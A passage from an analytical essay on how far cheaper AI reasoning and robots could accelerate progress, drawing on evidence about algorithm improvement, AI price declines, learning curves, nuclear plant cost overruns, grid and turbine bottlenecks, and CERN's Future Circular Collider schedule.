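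This is the broadest evidence that software improves faster, but it is weaker than it looks. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) gives the measured rates behind an earlier, 28-technology version of the method, and they range from 3% to 65% a year. The estimates for software are far above that range. The highest, for client-server applications on networks, is 229% a year. Compounded over twenty years, that is a more than 20-billion-fold improvement, and it is hard to identify anything about these applications that has improved that much. The ranking of technologies is more believable than the rates, though even the ranking could partly reflect how software companies cite patents.

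Algorithms are easier to measure because computer scientists can count the steps each one takes. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 "families", each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

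These gains depend on the size of the problem. One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method takes roughly n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and the best takes roughly n. On a list of a million numbers, the best method needs about a trillion times fewer steps. Little further improvement is possible, because any method has to read every number at least once. The Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* lists this family among those that improved far faster than hardware, while algorithms for building self-balancing trees, a way of keeping data in order, did not.

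Software therefore has limits unrelated to physical construction. In some algorithm families the best possible method may already be known, while in others a better one may exist that nobody has thought of. Faster thinking would help only in the second case. Sherry and Thompson's count covers exact solutions, but much useful software gives approximate ones, so the count may understate how much programs have improved in practice.

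### The falling price of AI

The most direct evidence about how quickly thinking becomes cheaper comes from AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, summarises a study of five tests in mathematics, science and games. The study tracks the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance over time, accounting for how much text the model has to generate. This cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

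In *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the Portuguese technology site Pplware reported the yearly rates that Epoch used for comparison. The halving times in the last column are calculated from those rates.

| Product | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | since 2023 | 13 | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 14 months |
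| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 4.7 years |
| Electricity for American homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 14 years |

The AI figure depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another group's estimates for two sets of mathematics problems. One set became 24.5 times cheaper to solve per year, and the other 3.2 times. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Developers may train their models to do well on such tests. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, also objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Even so, the lowest of these estimates is well above the rate for any other product in the table.

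The price of thinking, at least the kind that tests can measure, is therefore falling very quickly. This supports only the starting point of the argument. The table compares the price of an input, thought, with the prices of finished products such as batteries. When an input becomes 13 times cheaper, how much faster a field advances depends on how much it spends on that input, as in Jones's model. Another reader of the article pointed out that the cost of reliable work also includes retries, checking and human approval, and expected it to fall much more slowly.

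### What makes a physical product get cheaper

For physical products, the standard description is the learning curve. Engineers also call it Wright's law, after a 1936 study. Unit cost depends on how many units people have ever made:

c(Q) = c(1) · Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production and c(1) is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage every time. That percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings multiply the cost by 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so a unit ends up at about 11% of its original cost. Ten doublings also mean that cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold.

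If production itself causes the fall in cost, people have to build things to learn how to build them more cheaply, and thinking cannot replace much of this. Robots that expanded production would then lower costs by more than the savings on wages. If the fall comes mainly from research, more thinking could lower costs with less building.

Past prices do not settle whether cumulative output or the passage of time drives costs down. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas on cost data for 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with a simple time trend close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When production grows exponentially, the two formulas become the same, so prices cannot be used to tell them apart. For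 example, if cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20% learning rate produces a steady fall of about 10.6% a year, which a time trend would fit equally well.

The Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered weapons for reasons largely unrelated to falling costs. Singh and colleagues cite a study of this period by Lafond and others, which found that growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. For electricity generation, Jamasb (2007) generally found that research lowered costs more than production did. Both results suggest that AI could help a great deal, but that a substantial part of the progress would still depend on making things.

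### Solar panels and batteries

Solar modules and batteries fit least well with the claim that physical technology lags behind software. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of a watt of solar capacity, in 2013 dollars, fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330. By contrast, the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend.

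How fast batteries have improved depends on whether you measure price or energy density. The price of lithium-ion batteries fell about 14% a year from 1991 to 2024, to less than a hundredth of its starting level. But in Koh and Magee's data, the energy that the best batteries hold per kilogram rose by only 2.8% a year over more than a century. Manufacturers learned to make lithium batteries far more cheaply, while the chemistry improved slowly. Cheaper batteries benefit electric cars, but long-haul aircraft need batteries that hold more energy per kilogram.

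There is a similar contrast within solar power. Farmer and Lafond note that in recent years the cost of solar modules has fallen faster than the other costs of an installation, such as frames, wiring and labor. Both parts are physical, but the modules are made in a factory, while the rest of the installation is assembled on site.

### Small standard units and large special ones

A rival explanation for this pattern is how products are designed and made. Small, standard units mass-produced in factories improve quickly, while large units adapted to each site improve slowly.

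Part of the explanation is the number of units built. A manufacturer that has made a million panels has doubled its cumulative output about twenty times since the first one, while an industry that has built a hundred power stations has had fewer than seven doublings. At the same 20% learning rate, the millionth panel costs about 1% as much as the first, but the hundredth power station still costs about 23% as much.

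*Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2011) offers a reason why learning rates differ between technologies. In its model, a technology consists of components, and changing one forces changes in every component connected to it. Engineers pick a component, redesign its whole group at random, and keep the new design only if the group's total cost is lower. For example, if possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each component's cost has already fallen to 0.1, a random redesign of an unconnected component succeeds one time in ten. A redesign of three components that must change together succeeds about once in 220 attempts. In the model, learning rates are therefore lower for technologies whose components depend more on each other.

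Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, sorted energy technologies by the complexity of their design and by how much builders must customise them. Solar modules are simple and standard, while nuclear plants, whose costs have often risen, are complex and customised. The classification fits the historical record, but they made it already knowing which technologies had become cheap. A better test would be to take a technology that has improved slowly, make it in small standard units, and see whether its cost starts to fall like that of solar modules.

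The rival account can explain fast progress in chips, even though they are among the most complicated things people make. A chip contains billions of copies of a few tiny parts, and its designers divide it into blocks that they can work on separately. The rival account also predicts fast progress in software, because programmers can test a change in seconds and an extra copy costs almost nothing. The two accounts therefore differ mainly about physical products. Solar modules and lithium batteries favour the rival account because they have improved quickly even though they are physical products, like dams.

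If progress depends on the number of attempts, AI would help most where a simulation can replace a physical attempt. It might also reduce how much complexity slows improvement, since a good enough model could redesign many connected parts together instead of trying changes at random. Robots would help most in factories that make identical units. A robot crew could make a one-off dam cheaper, but it would not create the repetition that makes later dams cheaper.

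### The research and equipment behind the trends

Moore's law is the best known of these trends. Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, a growth rate of about 40% a year. The rate has been steady, but Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the industry had kept its research effort at the earlier level, chips would presumably have improved much more slowly.

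In these estimates, the number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. That spending also pays for equipment and test production, so the 18-fold increase doesn't show how much of the extra work was thinking, which AI could supply cheaply.

In Singh and colleagues' data, the number of patents in a field, which they use as a rough measure of research effort, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates between fields. The class of pharmaceuticals that improves by 7.1% a year contains more than 118,000 patents, the second-largest number of any technology in the study. This is a reason not to expect a field to speed up just because more people or machines think about it. Extra effort may still help within a field, since pharmaceuticals might have improved even more slowly with fewer researchers.

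Software progress depends on more than thought. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that programmers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but can explore most of them only once computers are fast enough. If that is right, algorithms that run many steps at once should have kept improving at the same pace, while those that must run in sequence should have improved more slowly, because only hardware for running many steps at once has kept up its rate of improvement. The post did not test this prediction.

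The dependence is clearer in AI, where the price of a given level of performance has fallen partly because companies have spent heavily on chips, buildings and power. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year and that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest AI data centres now need close to a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes.

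## Why power stations take so long and cost so much

A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt, roughly what the largest AI data centres use. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors both started and finished this century, took 11 years and $35 billion, while China builds a reactor in five or six years, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*. Robots could narrow only the part of that difference that comes from physical work, not the part that comes from licensing disputes or design changes during construction.

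### Where the extra money went in American reactors

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed accounting. It starts with the "overnight" costs of 107 American plants, meaning what each would have cost without interest, as if built in a single night. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled, which is a learning rate of −115%. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design still differed from site to site, so this isn't a clean test of how repetition affects cost.

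Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 cost accounts for one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987 to find out what had become more expensive. Indirect costs, which are the costs of supporting construction, made up 72% of the rise. They were mainly head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The rest of the rise came from the materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself.

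The reactor design had not changed in those years. According to the government database that supplied the figures, the causes were rapid growth in safety rules, companies' reactions to those rules, designs that kept changing, and too little time between engineering and building. Crews had to redo work when parts got in each other's way. Some of these problems came from cognitive work that engineers did too late or had to repeat. Indirect costs also grow with delay, because supervisors and temporary buildings cost money for as long as the site is open.

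For a closer look at physical work, the team modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost per watt is

C = Σ (V/Q) · (f·p + w/v)

where V is the volume of a part of the structure, Q is the plant's electrical output, f is the fraction of the volume that a material fills, p is the material's price, w is the hourly wage, and v is the volume a worker installs per hour. The sum runs over the parts and materials. Eash-Gates and colleagues then used logarithms to divide the cost increase among the variables. For example, if one factor quadruples and another doubles, the cost rises eightfold, and the first factor accounts for two thirds of the rise because log 4 is two thirds of log 8.

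From 1976 to 1987 the building's dimensions stayed the same, but the volume workers installed per hour fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, which doubled the labour in each cubic metre of concrete. From 1987 to 2017 the main change was a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, which relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency. This required a free-standing steel shell five times as thick as the old one, and the extra thickness was the largest single source of the cost increase in that period. Steel also became cheaper and faster to install, but this offset only part of the added cost.

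The team attributed roughly 30% of the containment's cost increase over the four decades to research and design, and the other 70% to changes in how work went on site. Interference with construction by safety inspectors and other safety staff accounted for about 30 percentage points of that 70%. These shares are less certain than the 72% for indirect costs, because the containment's direct costs were only 3–4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and the team had to judge why work slowed down. Safety also influenced the design changes, so regulation may have caused more than 30% of the increase.

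### Workers who spend most of the day waiting

Over the period Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, productivity fell by about 14% in American construction overall, and five to six times faster in nuclear construction. At Vogtle and at VC Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than assumed in the industry's cost guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The builders had switched to prefabricated modules partly to avoid such slow work. Crews could lift a module into place quickly, but they still had to weld it, connect its pipes and cables, and pass extra quality checks.

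Interviews with workers at earlier plants suggest that working faster might not help much. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little room, or were in the way of another crew. By Amdahl's law, robots that worked twice as fast in the productive quarter would make the whole job only 1.14 times faster. Halving the unproductive time would make it 1.6 times faster, and better scheduling might achieve that without robots. The interviews are about forty years old, and a site run by robots might work differently. For example, machines could deliver materials at night, though missing parts would still delay the work.

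### Vogtle and Hinkley Point C

Vogtle's owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. They planned to open the two reactors in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024. The final cost was two and a half times the original estimate, or more than $15,000 per kilowatt. Construction had started before the detailed design was complete, and the suppliers and workers had little recent experience building reactors. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. That year, VC Summer's owners abandoned their project after spending $9 billion.

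Hinkley Point C, in the west of England, is a pair of larger reactors of a French design, the EPR. According to Infobae's *EDF ganó un 26,6% menos en 2025* (2026), the French state company EDF now expects it to start operating in 2030, fourteen years after final approval, and to cost £35 billion in 2015 prices. That is almost twice the original budget. The expected cost in today's prices is nearly £49 billion, according to the Financial Times's *EDF pushes back Hinkley Point C start-up by another year* (2026).

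EDF has blamed inflation, shortages of labour and materials, the pandemic and slow civil engineering. It also said in 2024 that adapting the design to British rules had required some 7,000 changes, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. If so, an institutional constraint created a lot of physical work. Robots could do that work faster, but EDF could have avoided it if British regulators had accepted the French design unchanged.

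The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reports in *Sizewell C* (2026) that projects with the same reactor design as Hinkley Point C have run up to 14 years late, and that no comparable nuclear station anywhere has opened on time and on budget. Sizewell C, a planned copy of Hinkley Point C on England's east coast, should be fully operational in 2039. Investors committed more than two years later than planned, but the delay left time to prepare a complete, costed timetable, according to the National Audit Office's *Government adopts novel finance structure for Sizewell C*. If Sizewell C goes up much faster than Hinkley Point C, that will be good evidence that careful preparation and repetition can shorten a build without new construction technology.

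### How other countries compare

Most early research on nuclear costs covered only the United States and France. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs had risen much more slowly in several of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they had fallen. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

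Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused the original paper of selecting data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. The last objection is serious for anyone studying delay, because two plants with the same overnight cost look equally expensive in the data even if one took five years to build and the other twelve. But it does not explain why overnight costs themselves rose so much faster in the United States than in South Korea.

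The newest evidence comes from *China reins in the spiralling construction costs of nuclear power* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), which compiled costs for individual Chinese plants from public sources. Overnight costs fell by about half in the 2000s and have been stable since. Independent auditors have verified few Chinese cost figures, so their exact level is uncertain. Construction times are easier to check, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have built faster than the world median since 1990.

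China approved an average of ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*. That gives suppliers and crews steady work on similar projects. *The 15-Year Nuclear Construction Gap*, an article on an investment website, reports that later units of the Hualong One, a standard Chinese design, took 56 to 60 months to build, and attributes that pace to the experience workers, suppliers and managers had gained.

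Unlike solar panels, Chinese reactors have not become much cheaper as more were built. China kept adding reactors through the 2010s and avoided the cost increases seen in the United States, but its costs stayed level, which implies a learning rate near zero over that decade.

China's speed also depends on the design. Its first AP1000, at Sanmen, took about nine years from the start of construction in 2009, compared with a little over ten for each unit at Vogtle. Its first EPR, at Taishan, also took about nine. The five-year builds mostly use designs that Chinese companies already knew well. Unfamiliar designs therefore explain part of the difference in construction time that people often attribute to Western permits and politics.

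### What delay costs

Money borrowed for a power station earns nothing until the station opens, while interest accumulates. Suppose a company spends at an even rate over T years and borrows at an annual interest rate r. Each pound spent at time t grows to e^(r(T−t)) by opening day. Averaging over the whole period multiplies the overnight cost by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

| Interest rate | 2 years | 5 years | 12 years |
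|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 7% | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.30 | 1.93 |

At 7% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of £10 billion costs about £12 billion if it takes five years to build and £15.7 billion if it takes twelve. Shortening the build from twelve years to five would cut the total cost by 24%, even if the robots cost as much as the workers they replaced. If a government lends at 3%, a twelve-year build incurs no more interest than a five-year build at 7%, but the plant still takes twelve years to start supplying electricity.

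The cost of a delay also depends on when it happens. A year's wait before the owner has spent much adds little. If the same £10 billion plant stands finished for a year while its owner waits for permission to operate, it adds almost £900 million in interest. Robots that sped up the final repairs would therefore save more interest than robots that cleared the site a year earlier but left the plant half built for longer.

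Interest can exceed all other costs combined. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite government figures that put interest at about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35% for those begun a decade earlier. At 65%, interest multiplied the cost by almost 2.9. The formula gives that result for a rate of about 15% a year over twelve years. American interest rates reached such levels around 1980, so builders in that period suffered from unusually bad timing as well as slow construction.

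Finance can also delay a project before it starts. At Sizewell C, consumers began paying through their electricity bills in November 2025, and taxpayers and consumers share the risk with investors. The National Audit Office thinks these arrangements have lowered the cost of borrowing, but the project still has to raise the money. The energy economist Stephen Thomas points out in *Abandon Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and Wylfa* (Policy Brief, 2026) that Britain's National Wealth Fund has committed up to £36.6 billion to Sizewell C, about twice what it can lend to all its other projects.

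### Which stages robots could shorten

| Stage | What mostly determines its length | What robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Safety reviews, planning decisions, legal challenges | Almost nothing |
| Finance | Agreement among governments, lenders and investors | Nothing directly, though a shorter and safer build is easier to fund |
| Site work | Concrete, steel, welding, pipes, cables, inspections and waiting | A great deal, except for concrete curing and official inspections |
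| Equipment | Factory capacity for reactor vessels, turbines and transformers | Speed up production and help to build more factories |
| Commissioning | Heating and pressure tests, repairs, permission to load fuel | Speed up repairs and measurements, but not the tests themselves |

The stages of building a power station overlap, so robots shorten the project only if they speed up stages on the critical path. If the reactor vessel arrives after its building is ready, for instance, constructing the building faster would not finish the station any sooner.

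Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much automation might reduce the cost of the containment building. They assumed that machines already on the market would speed up work with concrete and formwork (the moulds that hold wet concrete in shape), and that the steel reinforcement would be better planned. In this scenario, direct costs fell by 34% from the 2017 level, and the machines accounted for only about 6% of what remained. The building would still cost 30% more than in 1976, because the newer design uses so much more material. They estimated a similar saving, 37%, from stronger steel and concrete.

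Civil engineering makes up 30–50% of a nuclear plant's cost. If the 34% saving applied to all of it, the plant would be 10–17% cheaper. That is less than the 24% saved by shortening a twelve-year build to five years at 7% interest, so robots might save more money by finishing early than by replacing workers. The 10–17% estimate may be too low because it covers specialised machines from before 2020, not general-purpose robots that could also weld pipes and pull cables. It also assumes that a nuclear regulator would accept the machines' work, which could make it too high.

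### Solar farms and gas plants

Solar farms need little work on site, yet they can wait for years to join the grid. Renewable power stations take one to five years to complete, and new transmission lines can take three to five times longer, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, citing the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. In the United States, the median project completed in 2025 had applied for a grid connection more than five years earlier, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up*. More than three of those years typically passed before the developer signed a connection agreement, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the same data.

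Most projects in the queue never open. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Grid operators therefore spend much of their time studying power stations that nobody will build. These studies are largely calculation, so AI could speed them up. Projects that reach an agreement may still not open quickly. American solar projects totalling 256 GW have a draft or signed agreement but are not yet operating.

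Waits to connect to the grid may be getting shorter. Projects that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in queues worldwide. According to the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*, the IEA thinks up to 1,600 GW of this could connect in the near term with grid expansion, better use of existing lines and more flexible rules. Robots could help build lines, but rules about who may connect and when would still matter.

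The wait for turbines now delays new gas plants. A large gas plant takes roughly two to three years to build, but the average wait for a turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to estimates in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Worldwide orders grew by 72% in 2025. The extra three years are presumably spent queuing for factory space, since a turbine is unlikely to take that much longer to make. In the terms used earlier, insufficient throughput has increased the latency of every new project.

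Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, but their order books are long. GE Vernova, one of the largest, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). It plans to produce 30 GW a year by 2030. At that rate, the existing backlog alone would take almost four years to clear. New factory machines typically take six to twelve months after installation to reach their planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026).

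Work in turbine factories is more repetitive than work on a one-off building site, so it suits robots better. The industry is also short of people skilled in precision casting, coatings and repair. More robots could raise output from existing factories and help to build new ones. The factories would still need cobalt, rhenium and other scarce metals for heat-resistant parts, so mining and refining might become the next bottleneck.

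### How much of the delay is physical

Nuclear construction is growing again, but slowly compared with computing. Nearly 90 GW of reactors was under construction in mid-2026, the most in more than 35 years (World Nuclear News, *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA*, 2026). China accounts for more than 40% of it (Investing News Network, *IEA Boosts Nuclear Outlook Amid Hormuz Energy Shock*, 2026). In the IEA's scenario based on governments' stated policies, world nuclear capacity rises from 420 GW in 2024 to 592 GW in 2035, or about 3% a year. The IEA does not present this scenario as a forecast, and it does not show what capable robots could do.

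Chinese companies have built large reactors in five or six years with human crews, so such projects do not have to take twelve. Concrete hardens no faster in China than in the United States or Britain, so the minimum time required for the physical steps cannot explain most of the additional time at Vogtle and Hinkley Point C. Better designs, better schedules and rules that stay the same from one project to the next could remove some of it.

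Institutions explain only part of this, though. The Chinese builders also had experienced suppliers and crews, which a country cannot create just by relaxing its permit rules. American and British crews lost their skills during decades with few new reactors. Robots might help here because the software that runs an experienced robot could be copied to a new site at once, although nobody has yet shown this on a nuclear project.

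Five years is a long time compared with how quickly AI improves, but China has not got far below it despite repeatedly building the same designs with strong government support. Five years is the best available estimate of the physical limit with present methods. If robots halved that build time and licensing still took four years, as it did at Vogtle, the time from application to opening would fall from nine years to six and a half. Reducing the licence review to one year would cut the total further, to three and a half years.

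## How the timetables of large physics experiments divide up

A particle collider has to run for years before physicists have enough data to answer the questions they built it for, so faster construction would shorten only part of the wait. The European laboratory CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring about 91 kilometres around, beneath France and Switzerland. The FCC is a good case to study because its planners have published a year-by-year schedule and a cost for each part.

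The FCC would first collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, to produce large numbers of Higgs bosons, which are connected with how other fundamental particles get their mass. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 at CERN's present machine, the 27-kilometre Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and now want to measure it much more precisely. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, unanimously adopted a strategy that makes the FCC the LHC's successor, according to Canelli's *Europe’s Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics—if it’s ever built* (2026). The final decision is due in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Gigantic new CERN collider aims to unlock secrets of universe*.

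### From approval to the last collision

The dates below come from *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), CERN's comparison of the machines it might build next.

| Stage | Years | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Council decision | 2028 at the earliest | Politics and money |
| Environmental review and permits | 2026–2031 | Institutions |
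| Component research and final design | until 2032 | Prototypes and engineering |
| Tunnels, shafts and caverns | 2033–2041 | Building work |
| Installing services and accelerator | 2039–2045 | Manufacturing and building work |
| Testing equipment and beams | 2042–2047 | Tests and repairs |
| Collecting data | 2048–2062 | Rate of collisions |

The programme takes 37 years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2062. Seven of those years pass before digging starts, thirteen go to building, two to testing, and fifteen to collecting data, including a one-year shutdown to add equipment.

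Much of the research left for the first seven years, when engineers are still designing the machine, consists of making and testing parts, so better thinking may speed it up less than one might expect. The two types of cavity that accelerate the particles each need only ten to twelve person-years of work, yet Arduini and colleagues expect that work to take five or six years. Two people could do the work on each type in that time, so a shortage of researchers is probably not what makes it slow. Finishing it early would not bring the digging forward, because the permits also take until 2031.

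Design work has already reduced the amount of construction needed for the Future Circular Collider. Since 2018, engineers have cut the planned ring's length from 97.8 to 90.6 kilometres, the number of permanent shafts from 18 to 12, and the depth of the deepest shaft from 578 to 400 metres (Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025, *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report*). The new ring is still 93% as long as the original design.

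### What tenfold faster construction would save

If robots did the thirteen years of building ten times faster, construction would take 1.3 years. The last data would arrive in about 2051, and the wait from 2026 would fall from 37 years to about 25. In a longer programme, in which CERN started digging in 2032 and ran the collider until 2070, the same robots would bring the final results forward to around 2058 and cut the wait from 44 years to about 32. In both cases, the whole programme would be at most about one and a half times faster, and instant construction would save only another 1.3 years.

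CERN could not use most of this saving without changing its other plans. It shut down the LHC in June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). The upgraded machine is due to run until the end of 2041. Arduini and colleagues say it will need so much money and so many staff that CERN cannot realistically start up another large collider before then, even if the new one is ready.

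A collider that robots finished in 2034 would therefore stand idle for more than seven years. If testing the equipment then took one year and tuning the beams took another year and a half, physicists could start collecting data in mid-2044. That is three and a half years ahead of the present plan, compared with almost twelve in the simple calculation. CERN could avoid the wait by closing the LHC early, or by finding a way to run it with fewer people, which AI and robots might help with.

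The same conflict affects the Compact Linear Collider (CLIC), a straight machine that CERN has studied as an alternative. Its planners think they could build it in seven years, but its schedule allows ten. The extra three years are unrelated to digging speed and are partly meant to keep CLIC from competing with the LHC for staff.

### Who pays, and how quickly

The first stage of the FCC would cost CHF 15.3 billion in 2024 prices. Civil engineering accounts for 40% of this, the accelerators in the main tunnel for 27%, services such as power and cooling for 19%, detectors for 10%, and the smaller accelerators that feed the ring for 4%. The estimate leaves out inflation, any reserve for unexpected costs, and about 15,000 person-years of work by staff at CERN and its partner laboratories. At CERN's average staff cost, that work would cost about CHF 3 billion.

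CERN does not yet have the money for the collider. According to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, it expects half from its member states and hopes for €3 billion from the European Union, while private donors have committed €860 million. This leaves a gap of roughly CHF 4 billion. Germany supports the collider but objects to paying for it through the EU budget, and the British government wants to cut its spending on particle physics by 30%. CERN still had difficult negotiations ahead in late October, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026).

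Robots could help here by making construction cheaper, even if they did not make it faster. Cutting the cost of civil engineering by two thirds would save about CHF 4.1 billion, enough to close the gap. CERN's fallback plan is a collider with lower maximum energies and two detectors instead of four, which would save a little over CHF 2 billion. Halving the cost of civil engineering would save more than that without giving up any of the science.

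Very fast construction would create a financing problem. CERN Courier reports that spending on the collider would be spread over about 15 years from the early 2030s, or roughly CHF 1 billion a year. If robots finished the work in 1.3 years, most of the bills would come due long before the member states planned to pay them. CERN would have to borrow the difference, persuade governments to pay sooner, or pause construction until the next year's contributions arrived.

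### Why collecting the data takes years

Physicists cannot order a particular particle from a collider. They cause a very large number of collisions and wait for the rare ones that produce what they want to study. The expected number of these events is

N = σ · L · t

where σ, the cross-section, measures how likely a process is, L is the luminosity, which measures how intensely the beams collide, and t is the running time.

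At the energy best suited to making Higgs bosons, σ is about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ square centimetres. The FCC's planned luminosity, totalled over its four detectors, is 3 × 10³⁵ per square centimetre per second. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 Higgs bosons a second, or about one every 17 seconds. Over the three years planned at this energy, the collider would make about two million.

Three years of running would produce about two million Higgs bosons, but only about one in 4,600 decays into a pair of muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. That leaves about 470 such decays. Chance alone makes a count of 470 uncertain by about √470, or 22, which is nearly 5%. The relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving it takes four times as much data. At the same rate of collisions, that would take twelve years instead of three.

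Better software might recognise decays that present methods miss, but it can't find more decays than the collider produced. If present methods already find 80% of them, perfect software would add only a quarter more data.

More equipment could shorten the wait, because each collision is independent of the others. Twice as many collisions per day supply the same data in half the time, so higher throughput reduces latency in a collider, unlike in a clinical trial. Under CERN's fallback plan, the FCC would have two detectors instead of four and would need nearly twice as long to collect the same amount of data.

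The LHC upgrade is an example of a better machine saving time. Arduini and colleagues list 0.05 inverse attobarns of data (a measure of accumulated collisions) a year for each main detector in the original LHC design and 0.25 after the upgrade. Once the upgraded machine reaches its planned rate, it will collect as much data in one year as the original design would in five. Its first full year at that rate would therefore make up for the four-year shutdown.

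Several changes could shorten the FCC's fifteen years of data collection, though none is easy. Beams take time to tune, so the plan allows for lower collision rates early in some runs. Perfect tuning from the first day would save about a year and a half. Better control software could achieve some of that saving, which makes tuning one of the few parts of the schedule that depend mainly on thinking.

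Better reliability and faster maintenance could save more time. The plan assumes 185 days of physics a year, with collisions for 75% of that time, or about 139 full days. A collider that never stopped could do all the planned work in less than five years. No real machine would run continuously, but robots that quickly repaired equipment inside the tunnel could bring the FCC closer to that.

Denser beams would also help, but they need more electricity. Electrons lose energy as radiation when they travel in a circle, and the accelerator has to replace that energy continuously. Doubling the number of electrons would roughly double both the collision rate and the power lost to radiation. The design limits this loss to 50 megawatts per beam, and the whole site would already draw up to 381 megawatts.

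CERN could also build a second ring and run the two side by side. Nobody has proposed this at CHF 15 billion, but it would be easier to justify if robots made tunnels and accelerators much cheaper. The second ring could also house the proton collider that CERN wants to build after the electron collider to reach much higher energies. Under CERN's plan, both machines would use the same tunnel, so the proton collider would not start until 2074. If CERN built the proton collider first, it could start in 2055 at the earliest. Even that schedule allows fifteen years for making the magnets, which account for about CHF 10 billion of the proton collider's CHF 19 billion cost. Robots in magnet factories might therefore save more time than robots in the tunnel.

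### Colliders that lost political support

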